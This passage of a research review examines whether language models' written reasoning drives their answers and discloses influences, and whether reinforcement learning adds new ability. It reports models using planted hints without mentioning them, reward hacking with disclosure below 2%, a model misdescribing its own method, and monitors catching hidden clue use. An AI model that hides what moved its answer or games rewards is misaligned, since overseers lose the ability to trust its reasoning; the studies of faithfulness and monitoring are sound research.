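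Du and colleagues applied the continuation test on a larger scale, to 1,800 solutions from each of three small Qwen3 models with their long reasoning mode switched off. They also tested a smaller set with it on. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential. Most solutions to the AIME problems still contained at least one such step, while solutions to easier problems often contained none.

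Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage. For example, if a model always evaluates a long expression of ANDs and ORs correctly, every continuation will include the same intermediate results, so no single step raises the probability of a correct answer. The apple steps in the table above are also examples of this.

That makes one of their conclusions doubtful. With its reasoning mode on, the smallest model had a better-than-even chance of success from the first step in 61% of its solutions, compared with 24% with the mode off. They infer that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But their test let the model write hundreds of further steps. A high probability at the start means that the model will reliably reach the answer by writing those steps, and it may still need every one of them.

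They also tested whether language models could pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. The models did this poorly without special training. After training, they did well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where 55–60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. In solutions that ended correctly, the figure was 8–16%. Mistakes are apparently easier to spot than the step that made a solution work.

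### Harder problems, more dependence

Models generally depend more on the written steps when a problem is hard for them. R1's answers settled early on recall questions and late on graduate-level science. Gemma followed more planted errors on the tasks it was worse at. The Qwen models' solutions to the AIME problems nearly always had a turning point. The cup game results also fit this pattern.

How difficult a question is depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the full-sized R1's answer from its activations much earlier than they could for its smaller distilled versions, presumably because the larger model had memorised more. If so, larger models should have more decorative steps on a fixed set of problems, but Zhao and colleagues found that they generally had fewer on MATH. Larger models may repeat themselves less, or model size may affect recalling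 a fact differently from working through a competition problem, and neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

The distilled model in Jia and Mu's table is another exception. It was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, with 52.4% on MMLU and 20.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, yet it followed far fewer planted errors on those two. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit, learned in training, of checking its own work. Training can evidently change how a model treats its text as well as its accuracy.

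All of these studies used open models. If the pattern holds for the strongest commercial models, their written steps should have little effect on their answers to everyday questions and a large effect on their answers to problems near the limit of their ability.

### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model no direct reason to use its steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tracked what happens to the steps during this training. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the text after every token and forces the model to answer:

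$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

$T$ is the length of the text in tokens, $p_k$ is the probability of the model's answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability after the whole text. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. Using base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.64 between 15% and 99%, and less than 0.01 between 96% and 99%. A CIR near 0 means the answer was as likely after a few words as at the end.

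Their other measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the text makes sense by itself. They remove the final answer from the text and give the rest to a second language model, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the second model gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient, since a text can pass with steps missing, but a text that fails is too vague to check. SR is unrelated to the quantity $S$ in Zhao and colleagues' score, which concerns the model that wrote the text.

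Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no previous training of this kind, on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, while accuracy generally improved. On geometry problems, the model wrote out slopes and line equations, and its answers came to depend on them more. On a task of rotating and cropping number grids, its text shrank to a vague plan, although it got more answers right.

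The likely reason is that the model didn't need the steps on some of the tasks. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, it did about 5 percentage points better on average when Yu and colleagues trained it to answer immediately than when they trained it with steps. On the other tasks, it did 18 points better when trained with steps. Both measures rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

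Two changes to the training raised both measures. In the first, the researchers showed the model worked explanations by o3-mini before reinforcement learning, on eight tasks where the measures were close to zero. With 64 explanations, CIR reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without any, and SR reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. With enough explanations, accuracy also improved, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. In the second, they added CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same.

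A developer can therefore train a small model to depend on its steps, at least on tasks like these. Measuring CIR involves forcing the model to answer early, so plans cause the same problem here as in the other tests that do this. A high CIR also doesn't guarantee that everything that influenced the answer appears in the text.

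## Does the written reasoning disclose what moved the model?

A model's written steps can lead to its answer without mentioning what influenced it. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, gives an example that asks for the probability of exactly 2 heads in 6 coin flips, which is 15/64, or about 0.234. The researchers added made-up metadata to the prompt that gave the answer as 0.24609375 and marked it as peer-reviewed. Two models with different training answered correctly without the metadata but switched to the wrong number with it. One worked out the right answer, then wrote that the metadata indicated a different one, while the other adopted the planted number and never mentioned the metadata.

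### Planting a hint and counting the mentions

Most studies of disclosure use a test of this kind:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the texts in those cases mention the hint.

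The share that mention it is the disclosure rate, which most papers call faithfulness. The following example uses invented numbers for 1,000 questions with four options each.

| Answer with the hint | Questions | Texts that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| same as before | 700 | not counted |
| the hinted option | 240 | 84 |
| one of the other two options | 60 | not counted |

The raw rate is 84 out of 240, or 35%. But models don't always give the same answer twice, and some of the 240 would have switched to the hinted option anyway. The 60 switches to other options help to estimate how many, because the hint doesn't explain them. They are spread over two options, so each option attracted about 30 by chance, and the hinted option probably did too. That leaves about 210 switches that the hint caused. If all 84 mentions belong to those, the corrected rate is 84 out of 210, or 40%. In general,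 with $n$ options, $M$ mentions, $H$ switches to the hinted option and $O$ switches to other options, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{M}{H-\dfrac{O}{n-2}}$$

This assumes that chance switches are spread evenly, which may be wrong. A model that missed a question the first time may be more likely to switch to the right answer than to another wrong one. If the hint points to a wrong option, these switches make $O$ larger, so the formula subtracts too much and overstates disclosure.

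### Early results and Anthropic's study

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early tests in 2023, before there were reasoning models. In one test, the prompt contained solved multiple-choice examples, with the options ordered so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question and argued for it in detail, even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and that the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

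The biased prompts changed the answer without any matching change in what the written reasoning mentioned. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simplest picture, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. The question must also affect the answer by some other route. The essay questions why anyone would have expected the question to act only through the written reasoning.

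In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic then tested reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

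The Anthropic researchers also studied how reinforcement learning affects disclosure. Rewarding correct final answers raised it only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to collect reward, they disclosed far less, mentioning what they were doing less than 2% of the time. Exploiting hints this way is a form of reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward in a way the developers didn't intend. An outcome reward is the same whether or not the text mentions the hint, so this training gives a model no direct reason to disclose it.

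### Twelve open models and three graders

For *Lie to Me*, Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. All the hints for each of the 498 questions pointed to the same wrong option. MiniMax-M2.5 switched to that option least often, in 20.2% of hinted runs, and Qwen3.5-27B most often, in 44.6%.

One kind of hint only reordered the options, so Young left it out of the main count. With the other five kinds, the answer switched in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate was lowest for Seed-1.6-Flash (39.7%) and highest for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (89.9%). Model size made little difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

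R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests several reasons, including a possible update to R1 and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The hints were also more explicit. Anthropic had shown the model Python code from a supposed grading program, while Young's hint explained in plain English which letter the grader expected.

Young didn't correct for chance switches. The models always picked the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness, but even an irrelevant sentence in a prompt can change an answer. Such switches would make disclosure look lower than it is, since the model has nothing to disclose.

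The choice of grader also affects the result. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had three graders mark the same 10,276 texts. A program that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models checked the texts the program had not flagged, the total rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%, the figure given above. The table compares the last two graders by type of hint, in percent.

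| What the hint claimed | Keyword search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Metadata attached to the question contains this answer | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 88.4 | 79.4 |

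The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. The keyword search and panel found an acknowledgement in 883 texts where Sonnet found none, and the reverse happened only twice. In a typical case, Young writes, a model says that the professor suggested B and that it also arrives at B after careful analysis. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

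Young considers both verdicts defensible. The text mentions the professor, so a reader can learn what might have influenced the answer. But it is misleading about how much the professor mattered, since the model had chosen a different option before it saw the hint.

Sonnet was sometimes the more lenient grader. In one text, a model wrote that D seemed most consistent with "the expected format", and Sonnet counted this as an implicit reference to the metadata.

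The models' rankings also changed with the grader. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the keyword search and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Rates from different papers, such as Anthropic's 39% and Young's 74.8% for R1, are therefore not comparable. No human graders checked the texts, so the study can't show which automatic grader comes closest to a careful reader. All three graders still classified at least a sixth of the texts as leaving the hint out.

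Most of these experiments plant wrong answers, and helpful hints may produce quite different results. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions harmful hints more often because they conflict with its own working.

### The reasoning text and the visible answer

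The counts so far cover only the chain of thought, which users of the strongest commercial models mostly don't see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) re-examined nearly the same cases, searching the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint's keywords appear | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| in both | 32.4% |
| only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
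| only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| in neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with the keywords appearing in its chain of thought 93% of the time but in none of its 819 final answers. With R1 and Qwen3.5-27B, the keywords usually appeared in both places. The type of hint also made a difference. Models mentioned the professor in both places in 58.8% of cases, but when the hint was presented as the model's own earlier answer, the keywords appeared only in the chain of thought in 72.2% of cases.

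The keyword search is crude and may exaggerate how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint, because words such as "expert", "consistent", "pattern" and "evaluation" can turn up in a long text for unrelated reasons. Final answers leave out most of the working anyway, so leaving out the hint is weaker evidence that the models hold something back than Young's title suggests. Young suggests in the paper that the gap is a side effect of training rather than deliberate deception. Whatever the cause, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

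### Ordinary questions, no hints

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also leave influences out of their written reasoning when researchers have planted nothing in the prompt. They asked 15 models plain factual questions about whether one thing is larger, later or further south than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. The right answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

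One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt pan in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt pan, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no 198 times out of 200. In one text, it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt pan is south of the river, it answered no 126 times out of 200, although the correct answer is yes. In one of those texts, it argued that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any practical sense. Neither text mentioned that the order of the names had made a difference.

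Arcuschin and colleagues had 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against this lean.

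GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs. Reasoning models had much lower rates. R1's was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 1.84% without extended reasoning to 0.04%, or two pairs, with it. Claude's rate rose slightly when it could write up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024, because it made up reasons for answers to some questions that it had declined to answer under the smaller limit for lack of information.

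These low rates show that this bias rarely has a strong effect on reasoning models, but not that the models would mention it if it did. The study counts all pairs, including the great majority where the model wasn't biased, whereas hint experiments count only the cases where the hint changed the answer.

It is also hard to be sure what caused an answer when researchers haven't planted a cause. In many of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts, such as by giving different release dates for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues think the model leans towards an answer and then finds reasons for it, and their probes could partly detect this leaning before the model began writing. They concede that the wording of a question might instead affect which facts the model recalls. In that case the written reasons would produce the answer, but a reader still wouldn't learn that the wording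 had affected it.

Researchers also found that a model would sometimes use an illogical step to reach the right answer to a hard mathematics problem and present the result as rigorously proven. When asked about that step separately, the same model classified it as illogical.

### Leaving something out and stating something false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A chain of thought compresses a huge number of parallel calculations into a few paragraphs, so it always leaves something out. They would call it incomplete, and keep "unfaithful" for a chain of thought that doesn't match how the model reached its answer.

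To support this, they asked small models the same hinted questions many times. They reasoned that if a model omits the hint only because it has to be selective, some of its other texts should mention it. With a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or was given as black squares next to an option, the extra texts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

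This is weak evidence that a single text is merely incomplete. If one text in ten mentions the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, whatever the reason the others omit it. People also normally read only one text. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their automatic judge was poor at spotting mentions. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

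Their other experiment is more convincing. They took texts that a model had written in response to a hinted question without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question, kept the text, and measured how likely the model was to choose the hinted answer:

$$p(\text{hinted answer}\mid \text{question, text written with the hint})-p(\text{hinted answer}\mid \text{question, text written without it})$$

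With the professor's hint, this difference was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint influenced the argument in the text, and the argument then made the hinted answer more likely. The metadata hint worked mostly without the text, presumably because it gave the answer away directly. In Qwen3-32B, the only reasoning model tested, texts written with the metadata hint even made the hinted answer less likely.

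So a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. That is a fair reply to the claim that the reasoning has no effect on the answer, but it doesn't help the reader much. The reader sees an argument for B and can't tell that the model would have argued for C if the professor had preferred C.

Barez and colleagues ask that the text include the critical causes of the answer, though they don't expect it to list everything either. A hint that changes the answer is surely a critical cause. Many researchers rely on the text to include such causes. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and 21.7% made a central claim that depended on the text accurately describing the model's reasoning. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

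Evidence about the length of written reasoning is mixed on whether omissions are due to compression. Zaman and Srivastava, whose view is that they are, cite a finding by Chua and Evans that models trained to reason at length disclose more hints. But in Anthropic's study, the texts that omitted the hint were longer than those that disclosed it.

Written reasoning sometimes contains false statements. In an example cited by Barez and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that a cosine was 0.8, which leads to 4, but the graph of its internal steps showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8. Claude's written reasoning therefore misdescribes its method, as did its claim to have carried the 1 in an addition, and a reader who trusts it is worse off than one who gets no explanation.

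### Clues that take some working out

In most of these experiments, a model can use the hint without writing any reasoning about it. If it reads that a professor favours B, it can use this within a single forward pass. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines what happens when a clue is harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One, a fake record of a change to a computer program, gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The model has to count the phrase's 54 characters to get the answer, 4,056.

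METR measured the probability a model gave to a clue's solution when it had to respond immediately. If this was 1% or less, METR classed the clue as requiring written steps. For the three kinds of clue METR had copied from Anthropic, the probability was 99% or more for every model it tested.

METR also doubted that Anthropic's correction for guessing works in all cases, so it avoided multiple choice. It used hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

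In 21,272 runs where the clue required written steps, METR found only three in which the model might have neither shown its work on the clue nor mentioned that there was one. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had disclosed few of Anthropic's simple hints.

The result depends on accepting either kind of evidence. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This passes METR's test because the text includes the calculation, even though it is wrong about where the calculation came from. When METR asked only whether the text mentioned the clue, the models did not reliably mention it, even when the clue was complex. Long derivations therefore tend to appear in the text, but the reader may not learn why the model did them.

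Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on them. METR notes that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often than usual.

A model's text can reveal that the model used a clue even when the text doesn't mention it. METR showed OpenAI's o3 the problem and the model's text, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 recognised 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those in which it hadn't. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, perhaps because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a proper derivation.

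METR's findings fit the evidence that models depend more on their written steps when a problem is hard for them, but METR studied models from 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning text of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less informative to monitors than that of its earlier models.

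## Does reinforcement learning add new ability or make existing ability more reliable?

If a base model solves the apple problem once in fifty attempts, and after training solves it every time, the training has made an existing ability more reliable. Some researchers think reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does little more than this. Others think it also helps models find solutions they could not find before.

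### One training update

Next-token training fits a model to texts that already exist, mostly written by people. In RLVR, the model learns from solutions it writes itself, and training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a training problem, $y$ is a solution sampled from the model, and $r$ is 1 if the automatic check accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. So $J$ is the model's average success rate on the training problems. The next-token loss scores each token separately, whereas $r$ is a single score for the whole solution. A solution that the model never samples has no effect. The steps don't count towards the score, which helps explain why the answer can come to depend on them less during this training, as Yu and colleagues found. It also helps explain why models have no direct incentive to disclose a hint.

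DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several solutions to the same problem. Each solution gets an advantage, which here means how much better it did than the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model samples eight solutions and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the two correct solutions more probable in their context, including any harmless mistakes, and makes the tokens of the other six less probable, including any good steps. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities.

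If all eight solutions are wrong, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the probability that a group of $G$ independent solutions contains both kinds, when each is correct with probability $p$:

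$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

If the model generates eight solutions to a problem, the chance that at least one is correct is over 99% for a problem it solves half the time, 15% for one it solves 2% of the time, and 0.8% for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. The model therefore learns least from the problems it rarely solves, even though these would extend its ability the most.

### R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

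DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. The model's AIME score rose to 77.9% during this training, and reached 86.7% when the developers took the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem. The training used no human solutions, so the rise to 77.9% can't have come from imitating new ones.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, a partly trained version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the start of the problem. During training, "wait" suddenly became more common in such passages. DeepSeek took this as evidence that the model was developing advanced strategies by itself.

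But base models can also go back and check their work. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba. The task was to work out how many residents of a town own all four of certain items, given how many own each item and how many own exactly two or exactly three. The model got a negative number, wrote that the number of residents can't be negative, and tried again. When that attempt also failed, it wrote "Let's try a different approach" and reached the correct answer, 73. The researchers had picked this text out of 2,048 samples, so such behaviour may be rare in the base model, but reinforcement learning didn't create it.

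The growing length of R1-Zero's responses is also hard to interpret. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

GRPO can itself encourage long answers. In its usual form, it divides a solution's advantage by its number of tokens, so a longer wrong solution gets a smaller penalty per token. An advantage of −0.58 comes to about −0.0012 per token in a wrong solution of 500 tokens, and a tenth of that in one of 5,000. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes this bias and reports that a model trained on both right and wrong solutions wrote longer answers than one trained only on right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that the bias favours short answers when solutions are correct. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a corrected version, Dr. GRPO.

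Longer text can still be useful, since a model that tracks a long series of cup swaps has to write down the results. But an artefact of training can also lengthen the text, so length alone doesn't show that the model has learned to think more carefully.

### Counting every problem a model can solve

To find out whether an ability is new, researchers need to know what the base model can do when it has many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. If each one is correct with probability $p$, then

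$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The base model that solves the apple problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of about 99%. In practice, researchers sample $n$ solutions, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct solutions out of eight, for example, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

A model can get better on one of these measures and worse on the other. The invented example below gives the chance of solving each of two problems in one attempt.

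| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics they started from base models, and for programming and pictures they started from models that could already follow instructions. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics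 and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several points. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
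| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, most of the improvement came in the first 150 training steps. After that, the model mainly got better at the problems it was training on, while the range of problems it could solve slowly shrank.

The solved problems also overlapped heavily. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample from a programming test, the starting model solved all but one of the 20 problems that the trained model solved.

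The trained model's loss of variety explains part of the result. When Yue and colleagues made the model's sampling more random, to match the base model's variety, it did slightly better at large $k$ but still did worse than the base model.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on long solutions from DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can supply new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning can only select from those the base model already has.

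Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view by studying the changes inside the network. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, they broke the change in each table of parameters down into simple components and kept only the largest one every ten training steps. The two models they trained this way, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, earned lower rewards on the training problems than with ordinary training, but did almost as well on new problems. They take this as support for the view that reinforcement learning mainly improves sampling. But a simple change in the parameters could still make a model better at every step of a long solution, so the finding doesn't show that the models already had the resulting abilities.

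### When the right answer is luck

A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem whose answer is a whole number may get it right by accident. Yue and colleagues present a solution to a problem about 900 residents as correct reasoning, but it reached the right answer partly by luck. The model added the four totals and got 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, giving the correct answer of 73. The method is sound, but a strict marker would not accept the working.

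*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such cases inflate the base models' scores at large $k$. The paper's alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution only if both the steps and the answer are correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues reused one of the pairs that Yue and colleagues had tested, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with the DAPO method. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek checked the steps of each solution several times.

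The base model caught up again on the usual measure, but on the stricter one the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the developers had collected the base model's training text. The difference was small on two easier tests because the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model did no better than the base model on Minerva, which has many physics questions. Its training had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

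Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rewarding correct answers improves the steps. Suppose a fifth of a model's solutions have sound steps, and these reach the correct answer 80% of the time, while the rest reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.32. In a large group, solutions with sound steps have an average advantage of about +1.03, and the others about −0.26, so training makes sound steps more common even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

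This is a good account of how training improves reasoning that the model already produces occasionally, but it doesn't explain how a model could acquire a kind of solution it never samples. The theorem also assumes that sound steps succeed more often than unsound ones, and Wen and colleagues accept that this may sometimes be false. In their training run, the model eventually got most of the easier training problems right nearly every time, but many of those solutions still had flawed steps.

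The results under the stricter measure depend partly on the judge, which was smaller than the models it judged and could make mistakes. Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by hand. On AIME problems that the base model solved in less than 5% of attempts, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. For the trained model, it was four of six. The sample is tiny, but there is no sign in it that the base model was mostly guessing.

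Programming is a better test, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of checks by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming as in mathematics. However, Wen and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues that found the opposite for another model, which kept its lead on a later version of the same test. So lucky answers explain some of the base models' success, but probably not all of it.

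### Problems that no sample solved

The strongest evidence for new ability would be a problem that the trained model solves and the base model fails in every attempt. Two studies from 2025 are often cited for results of this kind. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual. According to Wen and colleagues, the study found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss of range as measured by pass@k. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too early and kept to a single subject such as mathematics. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues argue that models acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones.

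Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, propose a simple explanation for how combining skills could work. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it gets all five right with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes $0.7^5$, or about 17%, which is roughly seventy times as high.

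The researchers tested this with four artificial systems of calculation that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' earlier training data. In one of them, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25 and wrap around after Z, so combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

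The base models had failed all 128 attempts at some of these test problems. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those problems in at least one of eight attempts, with an average success rate of about 60% on the ones they solved. The success rate on whole problems also closely followed the product of the success rates on the separate steps. But performance on some single operations got worse, mainly in the Llama and Gemma models, because training maximises the average reward without protecting each skill separately.

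Whether this counts as new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Wang and colleagues treat 128 failures as evidence that a model lacks the ability. But a model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has only a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024, the largest number Yue and colleagues used. If the base model had that success rate on the five-step problem, Yue and colleagues would probably see it solve the problem and count the ability as old.

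Cai and colleagues tried to extend what five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters can do by working on the problems they fail. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts at every training problem to measure its difficulty. Next, they trained the model on 20 to 43 solutions to problems it rarely or never solved, all written by a stronger model. They then ran ordinary GRPO on a suitable range of problems.

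On three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

These results can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the study compares the base model, ordinary reinforcement learning and the complete procedure, but not a model that learned only from the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model extends the range of problems a model can solve. The model may therefore have learned new methods from the teacher's solutions, and GRPO may have made it use them more reliably.

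Some of the scores also look strange. One of the five models is the DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning, yet in this study, before further training, it solved only 15.2% of the MATH problems at the first attempt and none of the 2024 AIME problems. The test conditions may have lowered its scores, for example by cutting off long solutions. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish before the cutoff.

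### Rewards that carry no information

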